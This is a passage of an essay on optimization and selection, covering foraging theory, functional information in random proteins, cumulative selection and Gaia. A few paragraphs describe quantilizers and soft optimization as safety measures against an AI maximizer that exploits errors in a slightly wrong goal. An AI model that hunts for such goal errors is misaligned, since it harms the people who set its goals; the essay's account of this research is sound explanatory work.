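Biologists have had the same argument about foraging. In *Is satisficing an alternative to optimal foraging theory?*, Nonacs and Dill deny that satisficing is a rival theory and argue that the optimality approach already supplies many testable alternative hypotheses. But in a passage that Callebaut quotes, they describe the model of a global optimum as "not so much a predictor of nature as a definition of nature". Callebaut thinks this makes the theory immune to evidence. Their position is defensible if the definition is only a framework and evidence can refute the specific models.

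Some of those models make predictions that could prove false. One predicts that an animal should leave a patch of food once its rate of intake there falls below the average it could get elsewhere, and so should stay longer in each patch when patches are far apart. Stevens, in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making*, reports that experiments support the direction of this prediction but don't necessarily match its numbers. Callebaut cites a review in which many foraging studies fitted a "robust-satisficing" model better. In that model, an animal aims for a critical amount of food and behaves in the way that would still secure it if its estimates were badly wrong. Data can decide between two models that predict different leaving times, but not between the words "satisficing" and "optimizing", because even the robust-satisficing animal maximizes its margin for error.

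The objection that the target is empty is right when someone names the target after the fact. It doesn't apply to "the animal will eat within the next 100 moves", because that could easily turn out false, and would about 99% of the time for an animal wandering blind.

### A mark that one option in twenty passes

A pass mark represents more optimization when fewer options meet it. If 5% of options drawn at random are acceptable, then by the formula for bits every acceptable option, from the best to the worst, scores −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. If only 1% were acceptable, each would score about 6.6 bits.

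If options differ in quality and the pass mark separates the top 5% from the rest, someone who draws options at random and stops at the first acceptable one will look at 20 on average. Their choice will lie, on average, 2.5% of the way down the full ranking. Someone who looks at exactly 20 options and keeps the best will end up about 4.8% of the way down on average. The first person does better for the same average effort because they stop early when they are lucky and carry on when they aren't, but they have to know where to put the mark.

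Repeating a test can also add bits, even if the pass mark stays the same. If the baseline is the blind wanderer, which has a 1% chance of finding a meal in time, an animal that gets one meal in time scores about 6.6 bits, and one that gets ten in a row scores about 66. But one more meal adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit if the baseline is Simon's sighted animal, which nearly always eats in time.

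Some AI researchers have proposed using a large target set on purpose. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on "quantilizers" addressed the danger of giving a powerful AI a slightly wrong goal. A system that searches for the highest-scoring action may well find one that scores highly only because of the mistake. A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do in the same situation. It ranks them by estimated value, keeps the best fraction q, and randomly picks one of those in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

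With q at 5%, no action becomes more than 20 times as likely as it was in the baseline. If people acting normally would cause a certain disaster once in a million tries, the quantilizer causes it at most 20 times in a million, even if its estimates of value are badly wrong. More generally, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the baseline. A maximizer has no such limit, because it can put all its probability on a single action that people would almost never take. The factor of 20 that limits the quantilizer's risk also measures its benefit, since every action it takes scores at least 4.3 bits, and 2^4.3 is about 20.

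Simon's stopping rule is a quantilizer if the options come up at random from the baseline, since the first acceptable option is then a random draw from all the acceptable ones. The guarantee disappears if a clever search supplies the options, because the first acceptable one might be very strange. Quantilizers are also limited in what they can achieve. If only one human attempt in a billion achieves something, a quantilizer with q at 5% can achieve it at most once in 50 million attempts. The limit on harm also weakens over separate decisions, since two draws in a row can make a harmful combination 400 times as likely as it is under the baseline.

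Jeremy Gillen's essay "Soft optimization makes the value target bigger" applies this to the problem of giving an AI good values. The "value target" is the set of value functions accurate enough to produce acceptable results. A system that maximizes hard heads for unusual situations where small errors in the function matter a great deal, so few functions are accurate enough. Gillen argues that a system that optimizes more gently stays closer to familiar situations and needs accurate values only there. Many more functions are then acceptable, which makes it easier for people to give the AI one of them.

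### Good enough, or better than the rest

Simon thought his conclusion also applied to evolution. In a passage from his autobiography, quoted in *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012), he wrote that natural selection "postulates satisficing, not optimizing", because it predicts only that survivors will be fit enough.

In *Good Enough*, the philosopher Daniel Milo argues that Darwin should have called his discovery "natural elimination". He thinks nature removes "the lethal and the luckless" and nearly everything else persists, so a trait doesn't have to be useful as long as it doesn't kill. He argues that Darwin went wrong by modelling nature on animal breeding, because a breeder wants as much milk or meat as possible for the least expense, while a wild animal only has to meet its own needs. One of his examples is colour blindness, which no breeder would select but which isn't harmful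 enough for nature to eliminate. He accepts that selection happens, and that a millimetre of beak could decide whether a finch lived or died in the harsh climate of the Galápagos. But he regards such places as exceptional, and wants biologists to presume chance until they have evidence of selection.

That last request is reasonable, and people have invented uses for traits that may have none. But Milo's best-known case doesn't help him much. He points out that giraffes often feed at or below shoulder height in the dry season, which counts against the old story that long necks evolved to reach high leaves. He adds that the tallest and largest males are the most likely to die in a drought. If so, selection is acting on differences in size among giraffes rather than tolerating them, at least in dry years, and it favours the smaller males.

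The American biologist George Williams rejected the idea of a standard of adequacy in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), long before Milo's book. According to Williams, selection depends only on which of the competing alternatives does better at the time, even if all of them are good enough to keep their owners alive.

Simon's wording is closer to Williams than it looks. He explained "fit enough" as "fitter than their losing competitors", which is a comparison and not a fixed mark. The difference doesn't show in his maze because only one animal lives there. If rivals moved in and ate half the food, the original animal's risk of starving before its next meal would rise from one in 22,000 to about one in 150, while an animal that sees four moves ahead would still be in practically no danger. The original animal's eyesight, once good enough, would become a serious handicap, although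 its eyes and its need for food hadn't changed. Franks reports that the biologists David Stephens and John Krebs criticized Simon's view, and grants that under competition "the efficient should replace the merely sufficient". He defends Simon's other claim, that the environment limits how well any animal can choose.

Williams's argument doesn't imply that every trait is as good as it could be. Stevens describes selection as optimizing "under constraints". Staying longer in a patch of food may bring in more energy but also expose an animal to predators, so a mediocre feeder may be a good survivor. Selection also has to build on what earlier generations left behind. These explanations can be too convenient, since anyone can imagine a hidden trade-off that makes a poor trait look ideal. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, whom Callebaut quotes, warned that a claim of optimization is "empirically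 vacuous" unless it rules out a good deal of accident.

Chance also allows some of the tolerance Milo describes. In a population with about 10,000 breeding members, genetic drift mostly determines which variants spread when their fitness differs by less than about one part in 20,000. Variants this close in fitness are all good enough in Milo's sense. In a population a hundred times as large, many of these differences are big enough for selection to act on.

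## Random proteins that bind ATP: a huge set that is still a small fraction

Whether "good enough" is a broad target depends on how many possibilities fall short of it. Nobody can list all the animals that might have existed, but possible short proteins are easier to count. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak described making trillions of chains with their amino acids in random order and looking for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell.

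### Six trillion random chains

The library held 6 × 10¹² proteins, each 80 amino acids long. Chemists cannot copy a protein directly, so Keefe and Szostak attached each one to the messenger RNA that encoded it. They passed the library through a column with ATP fixed inside it. Proteins that bound the ATP stayed in the column and so survived the round, while the others washed out. Keefe and Szostak then collected the survivors, copied their RNA, made new proteins from the copies and repeated the procedure.

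Brem (2001) reports in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* that 6.2% of the proteins bound the column after eight rounds. These fell into four families with no apparent relation to one another or to any known protein. Keefe and Szostak then added random mutations and kept selecting until about a third of the proteins bound. By then, one family had displaced the other three, and its best member bound ATP about 300 times as tightly as the pre-mutation proteins.

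Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one in 10¹¹ random chains of this length binds ATP. Finding four families among 6 trillion chains would suggest a lower rate, about one in 1.5 trillion, but the early rounds probably lost most of the binders because each sequence started as roughly a single molecule.

With 20 choices at each of 80 positions, there are 20⁸⁰ possible chains, or about 10¹⁰⁴. If one in 10¹¹ binds ATP, about 10⁹³ of them do. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could make one copy of each. By count, the target is extremely broad, but a random chain has only a one in 10¹¹ chance of hitting it, which is equivalent to about 37 bits (−log₂ 10⁻¹¹).

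Brette's complaint still applies to most of the sequence, because knowing that a chain binds ATP provides only 37 of the about 346 bits needed to specify it.

### How far to trust the estimate

*Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*, a follow-up study of the winning protein, notes that even 10¹³ sequences are an extremely sparse sample of what is possible. But these chains were close to a random sample, so the error in the estimated rate depends mostly on the number of hits, not on the fraction of sequences tested. A pollster can likewise estimate a vote from a thousand randomly chosen people in a country of any size. With only four hits, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about a quarter to two and a half times the observed one, which changes the score by less than 2 bits either way.

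Brem's more serious concern is that the proteins from the first eight rounds seemed to use their attached RNA to help bind ATP. If so, 10¹¹ chains without the RNA might not include a single binder.

Binding is also an easy test. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* puts the rate for ATP at one in 10¹², or about 40 bits. It cites another experiment in which random chains of 50 amino acids could lodge in a cell's membrane and block the uptake of an antibiotic at a rate of one in 10⁸, or about 27 bits. The paper argues that true enzymes are much rarer, because they have to hold a molecule in exactly the right position to change it and no fully random library has produced one. If a search through 10¹³ chains finds no enzymes, the rate is probably below about one in 10¹³, but the search can't show how far below.

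So 37 bits is a rough figure for one fairly undemanding job. Both Brem's doubt and the comparison with enzymes suggest a smaller target, which doesn't support the criticism that it is too large.

Dawkins wrote in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that the ways of being dead vastly outnumber the ways of being alive. The experiment found a similar imbalance for one protein function, with about 100 billion chains that don't bind ATP for each one that does. A living cell needs many working proteins at once. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium whose genome they had cut to 473 genes, 438 of which encode proteins. If each of those proteins were as hard to find as an ATP binder, and none could do another's job, a random set of 438 would all work about once in 10⁴⁸¹⁸ tries, or about 16,000 bits. These assumptions are crude, but the estimate would have to be off by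 thousands of orders of magnitude for "alive" to be a broad target among random sets of proteins.

### Functional information

Szostak wanted a measure of the information in a molecule that took account of what the molecule does. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't, because a random chain that does nothing is as hard to describe as one that works. In a short article in *Nature* in 2003, he proposed counting how many other molecules of the same size can do the same job at least as well. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, with Szostak as a co-author, extended the idea to any system that can take many configurations. They choose a function x, and write Eₓ for the degree to which a configuration performs it. The functional information is

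I(Eₓ) = −log₂ (M(Eₓ) / N)

where N is the number of possible configurations and M(Eₓ) is the number that perform the function at least that well.

This is the formula for bits of optimization, with a baseline that makes all configurations equally likely. Szostak orders the configurations by a function that a researcher names and can measure, such as how tightly a molecule binds, while Yudkowsky orders them by the preferences of whatever is doing the optimizing. Szostak's version suits natural selection better, since natural selection has no preferences.

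Hazen and colleagues illustrate the measure with a ten-letter message reporting a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. "FIREONMAIN" would work, and so might some misspelled versions. They guess that about 1,000 strings would bring a fire engine to roughly the right place. There are 26¹⁰ possible strings, about 141 trillion, so each working message scores about 37 bits. Binding ATP gets the same score, although the set of working proteins is about 10⁹⁰ times as large as the set of working messages.

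The score rises if the molecule has to perform its function better. James Carothers and colleagues, whose data Hazen's team used, found 11 classes of RNA molecule that bind GTP, a close relative of ATP. Among random RNA sequences, those that bound ten times as tightly were about a thousand times as rare, so requiring the tighter binding added about 10 bits. If proteins followed the same rule, which is only a guess, the 300-fold improvement in Keefe and Szostak's later rounds would add about 25 bits to the 37 for binding at all.

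The measure also works for a test that doesn't rank the survivors. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) applies it to a simulated protocell, a container much simpler than a real cell. The protocell is viable only with a suitable genetic strand. There were far too many possible protocells to search, so the calculation used 160 strands that the researchers had already simulated. Picking one viable strand from 160 can score at most 7.3 bits, even if viable strands are extremely rare among all possible ones.

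That limit comes entirely from what we choose to count. *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026) finds the same difficulty with synthetic materials. Researchers haven't agreed on which set of materials to compare them with or how well a material must work to count, so the scores are useful only for rough comparisons.

### A proposed law of nature

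In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023), the astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and their colleagues propose as a law of nature that a system's functional information increases whenever selection for some function acts on many different configurations of the system. They mean the law to cover stars and minerals as well as organisms.

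They count lasting as a function. A mineral has static persistence if no easy reaction would turn it into something more stable. A star or an animal has dynamic persistence, which means it lasts by keeping a process going while matter flows through it. They add a third kind of selection, which favours systems that keep producing new functions. On this view, even the simplest survival test can increase information. The cosmos began with about 20 kinds of mineral, and Earth now has more than 5,900.

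Part of the law is true almost by definition. For a fixed function and set of configurations, requiring a higher degree of function can only shrink the set that qualifies, so raising the degree of function also raises the functional information. But a survival test with a fixed pass mark would stop adding information once everything passed. Wong and colleagues therefore need either the pass mark to rise, as it does when viruses and the cells they infect keep evolving against each other, or the number of possible configurations to grow.

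A score can rise just because more configurations become possible, which is a doubtful kind of progress. Suppose that 1,000 of a million possible minerals can last on a planet's surface, so each scores about 10 bits. If new elements arrive and make a billion minerals possible, but only the same 1,000 can last, each now scores about 20 bits without having become more durable. The dummy variables discussed earlier inflated a score in much the same way, though here the extra possibilities are physically real.

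Critics have mostly criticized the proposed law as untestable. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) quotes the physicist Sara Walker, who doubts that an experiment could show the law to be right or wrong and asks "What would the experiment look for?" Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate functional information for most physical objects, including a single living cell. He compares this to the asteroid belt, whose motions are too complicated to calculate exactly, though engineers understand them well enough to steer spacecraft through it. The comparison makes the law seem easier to test than it is, because astronomers can check their approximations against the asteroids' actual positions, and nobody has an independent measurement of a cell's functional information.

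Wong and colleagues suggest one test. Saturn's moon Titan has an atmosphere rich in methane, which sunlight breaks down into hydrogen and other compounds. If some of those compounds formed graphene, a sheet of carbon atoms that holds hydrogen well, the stored hydrogen could help make new methane and keep the process going. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for graphene there. But ordinary chemistry might produce graphene anyway, so the test would also need evidence that graphene became common because it helped the atmosphere last.

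Biologists have objected to the account of selection. Root-Bernstein argued in a letter that evolution isn't driven towards complexity and that the proposal overlooked how common simple organisms are. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) answer that they never claimed everything becomes complex, and that bacteria are less simple than they look because they live in communities that share nutrients and divide up tasks. They also agree that biological selection works through uneven survival and reproduction, with no agent steering it. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, Lynch (2025) complains that physicists, chemists and geologists announce new principles of evolution without seeming to know the existing theory. That theory already covers cases where selection favours simpler organisms, such as parasites that lose organs they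 no longer need. Wong and colleagues can accommodate such losses by saying that information increased for whichever function selection favoured, but this makes the law even harder to refute.

### The same test among close relatives

All of these large scores compare working things with random ones. But organisms inherit proteins that already work, sometimes with a small change, rather than starting as random chains of amino acids.

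In 2004, Guo, Choe and Loeb measured the effect of such changes on a human enzyme that repairs DNA. About 34% of random changes to a single amino acid inactivated the enzyme, so about two thirds of the mutants still worked. Against this baseline, a mutant that still works counts as only 0.6 bits of optimization.

A chain of 80 amino acids has 1,520 possible single changes, since each position could hold any of 19 others. If two thirds of these changes leave the protein working, about 1,000 mutants work, which is a broad target among the chain's single-change neighbours. There were also about 1,000 working fire messages, but they scored 37 bits because there were 141 trillion possible strings. Even 10⁹³ working proteins are a small target among all possible chains.

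The critics are therefore right about an organism's immediate relatives. Their case is even stronger for actual offspring than for mutants, because most offspring of a simple organism have no new mutation. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, only about one cell division in a thousand produces one. Nearly all the offspring of a healthy bacterium in a flask with good growing conditions are viable, so survival counts for close to zero bits when they are the baseline.

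The more a protein is randomly changed, the less likely it is to still work. The biochemist Dan Tawfik and his colleagues studied an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin-like antibiotics, so a bacterium whose copy stops working dies when exposed to the drug. About half of the versions with three random changes still worked, so survival halves the set of possible versions, which is 1 bit of selection. Almost no versions worked when a tenth of the amino acids had changed.

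The small score near a working protein is roughly consistent with the large score among random chains. A random chain of 80 amino acids differs from any given protein of that length at about 76 positions. Spreading 37 bits over 76 changes gives about half a bit each, close to the 0.6 bits for a single change in the repair enzyme. The agreement is partly luck, because these are different proteins and the effect of one change depends on the others. Still, it shows how a test that hardly matters for one mutation can matter a great deal for many. If each random change has a two-thirds chance of being tolerable, a protein that accumulates 60 of them without selection has about one chance in 40 billion of still working.

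Existing proteins have changed far more than that since their lineages began, and they still work. Selection removed the failures along the way, a few at a time, so no lineage ever had to find a working sequence by drawing from all 10¹⁰⁴. (The case of the letter lock deals with how much this step-by-step route helps.)

### Measuring what selection has achieved

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, use the widest baseline, which gives equal weight to every possible type of organism. They rank these types by fitness in a particular place and time. They define their measure, reproductive information, as how much the theory of natural selection shortens the description of an organism found there.

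Suppose there are only 14 possible types, and each needs a code word made of 0s and 1s. The shortest 14 code words are two with one digit, four with two digits and eight with three. Someone with no theory would assign them at random, so any given type would get 2.4 digits on average. Someone who expects fit types to be common would give them the shortest words. The fittest type would then need only one digit, and the saving of about 1.4 digits is its reproductive information.

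Peck and Waxman prove that the saving is always within 4 bits of a simpler quantity, log₂(Ω/Q), where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number at least as fit as the one observed. With 14 types the gap is noticeable, since log₂(Ω/Q) is at most log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits. They expect real organisms to score thousands of bits or more, so the gap would hardly matter. They note that log₂(Ω/Q) is a special case of functional information, with fitness as the function. It therefore also measures bits of optimization with a uniform baseline. Because fitness ranks the survivors, the score includes bits for rank as well as survival.

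An easier method is to count the positions in a genome where a small change usually lowers fitness. Biologists say these positions are under purifying selection. Each can hold one of four DNA letters, so each counts as 2 bits. At least 7% of the human genome is under purifying selection, which comes to about 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 English books. This method covers only genomes that differ slightly from the existing one, and Peck and Waxman show that this restriction can be badly misleading.

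Their example uses an extreme version of a standard model of evolution, in which the effect of every letter depends on all the others. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters and evolves until any single change would make it worse. On average, this takes only about 17 beneficial mutations. Every position is then under purifying selection, so counting positions gives the genome 10 million bits. But selection has changed only about one letter in 300,000, and the rest are as random as they were at the start.

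Ranking the genome among all possible genomes gives a much more believable answer. It is fitter than all 15 million of its neighbours, the genomes that differ from it by one letter. In this model, a genome's neighbours are no more like it in fitness than genomes picked at random, so being fitter than 15 million of them typically puts it in about the top 15-millionth of all genomes, or about 24 bits. The effects of letters depend on one another less in real genomes than in this model, but they still do, so counting positions could still give too high a number.

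An advantage of the wide baseline is that DNA with no effect on fitness doesn't change the result. If 100 letters have no effect, they multiply both the number of possible types and the number at least as fit by 4¹⁰⁰, so the ratio stays the same. But like Yudkowsky's formula, the wide baseline can't be used to distinguish a lucky accident from the work of selection.

The ranking also depends on place and time. A cactus may rank near the top in a desert, and Peck and Waxman point out that finding one is evidence that the surroundings are dry. If the cactus is moved to a bog, it loses most of its reproductive information, although its genes have not changed.

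## A letter lock and a living planet: what a survival test can find without competition

No realistic number of random draws would find a set of proteins that could run a cell. Lineages found such sets by making small changes and keeping those that worked. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins illustrated the advantage of this with a computer program that bred strings of random letters until they spelled a line from *Hamlet*. Rudy Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, removes the breeding and considers a single object with no rivals or offspring, so anything it achieves comes from keeping successes rather than from competition.

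### Three locks

Arthur's lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and opens only when the wheels spell METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who doesn't know the phrase spins the wheels once a second. How long they take to open the lock depends on what happens to a wheel that lands on the right letter.

If nothing happens to it, the whole phrase has to come up in a single spin. With b letters in the alphabet and L wheels, the expected number of spins is

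T = b^L

which here is 26²³, or about 3.5 × 10³². That many spins would take about 10²⁵ years, close to a quadrillion times the age of the universe.

Now suppose that a wheel showing the right letter stays put while the others keep spinning. Let p be the chance that a spinning wheel lands on its right letter, which is 1/26. If the wheels can only lock in order, from left to right, the expected number of spins is

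T = L/p − (L − 1)

The main term is 26 spins for each of the 23 wheels, and the correction allows for lucky spins that set several wheels in a row. The total is 576 spins, or just under ten minutes. If the wheels can lock in any order, it falls to roughly

T ≈ (ln L + γ) / p

where ln L is the natural logarithm of L and γ is a constant, about 0.577. This comes to about 97 spins, or just over a minute and a half. The time grows so slowly with L because the wheels all make progress at once. More than half of the early spins set at least one wheel, while the last wheel takes 26 spins on average. A lock with 46 wheels would need only 18 more spins than one with 23.

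Dawkins called the blind method single-step selection and the methods that keep correct letters cumulative selection. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, used the any-order version to answer the claim that evolution has not had enough time. They imagined a population replacing the genes at 20,000 places in its genome with better ones. They estimated that a population with a million births a year gets about 250 new mutations in each gene every year, and guessed that one in 10,000 is an improvement. Each gene therefore has about a 1 in 40 chance of improving in a given year. Waiting for all 20,000 improvements to appear in the same year would take 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, a number with more than 32,000 digits. If the population keeps each improvement as it appears, about 400 yearly rounds are enough. Real populations would be slower, because chance eliminates many beneficial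 mutations early and the rest need time to spread.

Blind guessing can still be too slow to be practical when the target is much larger. Suppose the lock opens on any of 10²⁰ phrases instead of one. The score for opening it drops from 108 bits to 42, but blind guessing at one guess a second still takes about 100,000 years.

The lock doesn't need to rank letters either. Each wheel has its own pass-fail test, which one letter passes and 25 fail. Together, the 23 tests rank whole phrases by how many letters are correct, and the search moves up that ranking. Ashby's homeostat had only one test for the whole machine, but it had only 390,625 combinations, few enough to try blindly.

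An organism can't always keep a half-finished phrase, because every stage has to be alive. Arthur illustrates this with word ladders, puzzles where you turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time. If nonsense is allowed, HEAD becomes TAIL in four changes, through TEAD, TAAD and TAID. If every step has to be a real word, Arthur's route takes five, through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. The lock that sets its wheels from left to right stands for a case with only one workable route. A real lineage may have no workable route at all.

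### The same target can be easy or hopeless

All three locks have the same target, one phrase out of 3.5 × 10³², and opening any of them scores 108 bits. Yet one takes 10²⁵ years to open and another takes less than two minutes. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised this problem in the comments under *Optimization*. He argued that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, and that a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little or misleading structure.

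Mathematicians have since worked out examples of the hard kind. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how long a population takes to find a DNA sequence that does a new job. The target is every sequence that matches some ideal sequence closely enough, and all sequences outside the target are equally fit. Because DNA has four letters, a random sequence matches the ideal at about a quarter of its positions. They proved that if the target requires a larger share of matches than that, the expected search time grows exponentially with sequence length.

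If a sequence of 1,000 letters must match at half its positions, the target contains about 10⁵³⁸ sequences, but a random sequence has only about a 1 in 10⁶⁴ chance of being one of them. Bacteria have had roughly 10¹⁴ generations since life began. Having many populations search at once doesn't help much, because the number needed also grows exponentially.

The blog post *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) dismissed these arguments as trivial and close in spirit to creationist ones. The criticism is partly fair. If no sequence outside the target is fitter than another, selection can't act until the population reaches the target, so the theorem is mostly about drift. But it still shows that a huge set of acceptable outcomes can be hard to hit. Chatterjee and colleagues also described how evolution could reach a target faster. Cells sometimes copy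 a whole gene by accident, and the spare copy may be only a few mutations away from a new function. Most spare copies drift away without gaining that function, but if new ones keep appearing, the number of attempts needed grows only as a power of the sequence length.

A population can be slow to reach a fitness peak even when every uphill path leads there. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) describes landscapes with a single peak that can be reached from any starting point in fewer than n uphill steps, where n is the number of genes. A population that adopts any improvement that arises will usually miss this short route, and the expected number of steps it takes grows faster than any power of n.

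One reader suggested to Legg that a transformation could turn a hard space into an easy one, so that targets in both could be compared fairly. Legg agreed that such transformations exist. For example, sorting all the states from best to worst makes the best one trivial to find, but doing the sorting already requires solving the problem.

Yudkowsky replied that how hard a problem feels is different from how much optimization goes into solving it. Once Deep Blue's programmers had built the chess computer, they could win a game by pressing a button, but the machine still had to outplay Garry Kasparov. He also suggested treating the order of a search as a kind of baseline, with the most weight on the places the searcher looks first. Legg was not persuaded, because a very simple program on modest hardware can score very high on a problem with a smooth slope, and nobody would call that program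 a powerful mind.

Legg is right that the score doesn't measure difficulty. Yudkowsky's baseline accounts for the difference between the locks, but it also changes what the score means. A self-locking lock usually shows the phrase after ten minutes of spinning, so if that is the baseline, finding the phrase scores less than one bit. The 108 bits measure how special the phrase is among all phrases. To know whether selection could find it, we also need to know what happens to the intermediate phrases.

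### Sieves, and why memory matters

The philosopher Karen Neander described a device that only seems to perform cumulative selection. A tall cylinder contains a series of meshes, each finer than the one above. Someone pours in beads of mixed sizes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. The selection looks cumulative because each mesh filters the beads that passed through the last one. But the finest mesh alone would let through the same beads, since any bead that can pass it can pass all the others.

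Filters that test different properties, such as size and then weight, select more narrowly together than either does alone. Repeating an unreliable filter also gives a purer result, which is partly why the ATP experiment needed several rounds. But no series of filters can produce an item that wasn't in the original stock. A stock of N random items can be expected to contain something about as rare as one in N, so filtering it supplies at most about log₂ N bits. By Arthur's calculation, a billion random tries are enough to find a phrase of about six letters, and a billion people making a billion tries each can find one of only about 12, because squaring the number of tries doubles the length.

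Cumulative selection gets past this limit by producing new variation after each success. Arthur gives three conditions for it:

1. The features of a system vary randomly over time.
2. Some states of the system last longer than others.
3. How long the current state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted.

The sieve fails the first condition because the beads never change. A feature that makes no difference to how long the system lasts fails the second. Blind spinning fails the third condition, which Arthur calls memory. These conditions resemble the standard ones Lewontin set out for natural selection in 1970. Arthur shows that a reproducing population is a special case in which inheritance is the memory.

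The self-locking lock meets all three conditions without reproducing. In the any-order version, a lock with no correct letters gets its first one after fewer than two spins on average, while a lock with 22 correct letters stays unchanged for an average of 26. Bad states change sooner than good ones, so someone who looks at the lock at a random moment will probably see a fairly good state.

Memory can be imperfect, but not very imperfect. Let ν be the chance, at each spin, that a wheel already showing the right letter comes loose and spins again. Arthur calculates an error threshold, a value of ν above which the search stops being cumulative. For the any-order lock it is

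ν = 1 / ((b − 1)(L − 1))

or 1 in 550. The threshold drops as the phrase gets longer, because there is more to lose.

Arthur describes the search above this threshold as effectively random, but the same equations give a more gradual decline. In the long run, each wheel shows its correct letter a fraction 1/(1 + 25ν) of the time. At the threshold, the lock shows the complete phrase in about 36% of spins. If wheels come loose five times as often as that threshold, on about 1 spin in 100, the phrase rarely shows but still turns up within about 20 minutes on average. At 1 spin in 10, it takes about 100,000 years, as long as blind guessing takes when there are 10²⁰ acceptable phrases.

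### Rocks on a beach

Waves wear away soft rocks faster than hard ones, so the rocks left on a beach get harder on average. The biologist Leigh Van Valen gave a similar example in 1989. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, while its quartz grains survive as sand. Van Valen considered this a real case of natural selection, and even a creative one, because it makes beaches.

Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, agrees that it is natural selection but calls the outcome uninteresting. The philosopher Justin Garson had tried to exclude rocks, arguing that they don't affect one another's survival and so don't form a population. Bourrat replied that pebbles small enough for the waves to lift knock against one another, but that this hardly makes them more like organisms. Bourrat accepts that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion, though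 much more weakly than a heart has the function of pumping blood.

The beach is a sieve by Arthur's conditions, because each grain either lasts or doesn't and none of them gets any harder. Under Flint's broader definition, it counts as an optimizing system in the same weak way as a ball in a valley. If someone tips soft stone onto the beach, the waves grind it down and the beach returns to being mostly hard. The results differ because Flint requires that a system reliably reach its target, while Arthur requires that it be able to build on what it has already found.

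### One planet and no offspring

The Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s, holds that life and its surroundings form a self-regulating system that keeps the Earth habitable. Andrew Watson and Lovelock showed how this could work in a model called Daisyworld, where black daisies absorb sunlight and white ones reflect it. When the planet is cold, black daisies do better, and their spread warms it. When it is hot, white daisies do better and cool it.

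Dawkins objected in 1982 that natural selection couldn't have produced such a system. There is only one Gaia, so there is no population to select from, and it has no daughter planets to inherit its good qualities. Daisyworld doesn't resolve this objection, because the model assumes daisies whose effect on the temperature happens to limit their own spread. Dawkins's objection is that nothing would have selected for life of that kind over life that made bad conditions worse.

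The biochemist Ford Doolittle was an early critic of Gaia too, but in 2014 he argued that survival alone might be enough. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* explains the idea with a population of things that could live forever, don't reproduce and don't compete. Some happen to have or acquire features that make them less likely to die, and after a long time most survivors have such features. If many planets once had life, those that still do will mostly be ones where life kept conditions stable. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), Doolittle accepts that Gaia doesn't satisfy Lewontin's conditions but argues that the hypothesis would make sense if biologists extended them to include differences in persistence.

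In 2018, Timothy Lenton and colleagues called this "selection by survival" and discussed a second process, "sequential selection", that needs only one planet. Life upsets the climate, mostly dies back, and starts again in a different arrangement, until it comes across one that lasts, much as the homeostat did.

The number of planets and attempts limits how much either process could find. The Milky Way has roughly 10¹² stars, with at least one planet each on average. Under the generous assumption that 10¹² planets started out with life, one round of filtering them supplies at most about 40 bits, since 2⁴⁰ is about 10¹². That would be enough to get eight letters of the lock's phrase right. Sequential selection would add only another 12 bits if life on each planet started afresh every million years for four billion years, making 4,000 attempts.

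Arthur concludes that luck can't explain Gaia, because a planet-wide system of interlocking chemical cycles must be far too complex to find this way. That seems premature, because nobody has measured how rare such systems are among planets with life. If one in a billion were stable by chance, the galaxy would contain about a thousand. The limit also depends on how many planets one counts. The observable universe might have 10²⁴, which would raise the limit to 80 bits, and the whole universe may be much larger.

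It is also no coincidence that people live on one of the lucky planets, since they couldn't have evolved on the others. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) therefore treats Gaia as an observer effect if these two processes explain it. This could explain why the Earth has stayed habitable, but it gives no reason to expect a planet to get better at staying habitable. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* makes this point and argues that such improvement would need a mechanism within the planet.

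Letting the planets change over time doesn't raise the limit if their mistakes are fatal. Suppose that every so often each planet undergoes a change that only one in 100 survives. After six such changes, only one of the 10¹² planets is left. Each change supplied 6.6 bits, so the total is again 40. Bacteria can go through such rounds indefinitely because the survivors multiply and refill the flask, but planets don't reproduce. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* describes the problem in terms of variety, which can only shrink if nothing replicates.

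The lock escapes the limit because its mistakes aren't fatal. A wheel that lands on the wrong letter spins again, while wheels with the right letter stay where they are. A living planet could escape it too if its disasters left most of its successes in place, and there is some evidence that the Earth's did. Life survived at least two periods around 700 million years ago when ice covered most of the planet, and several mass extinctions since. The survivors kept the basic chemistry of their cells and many of the nutrient cycles.

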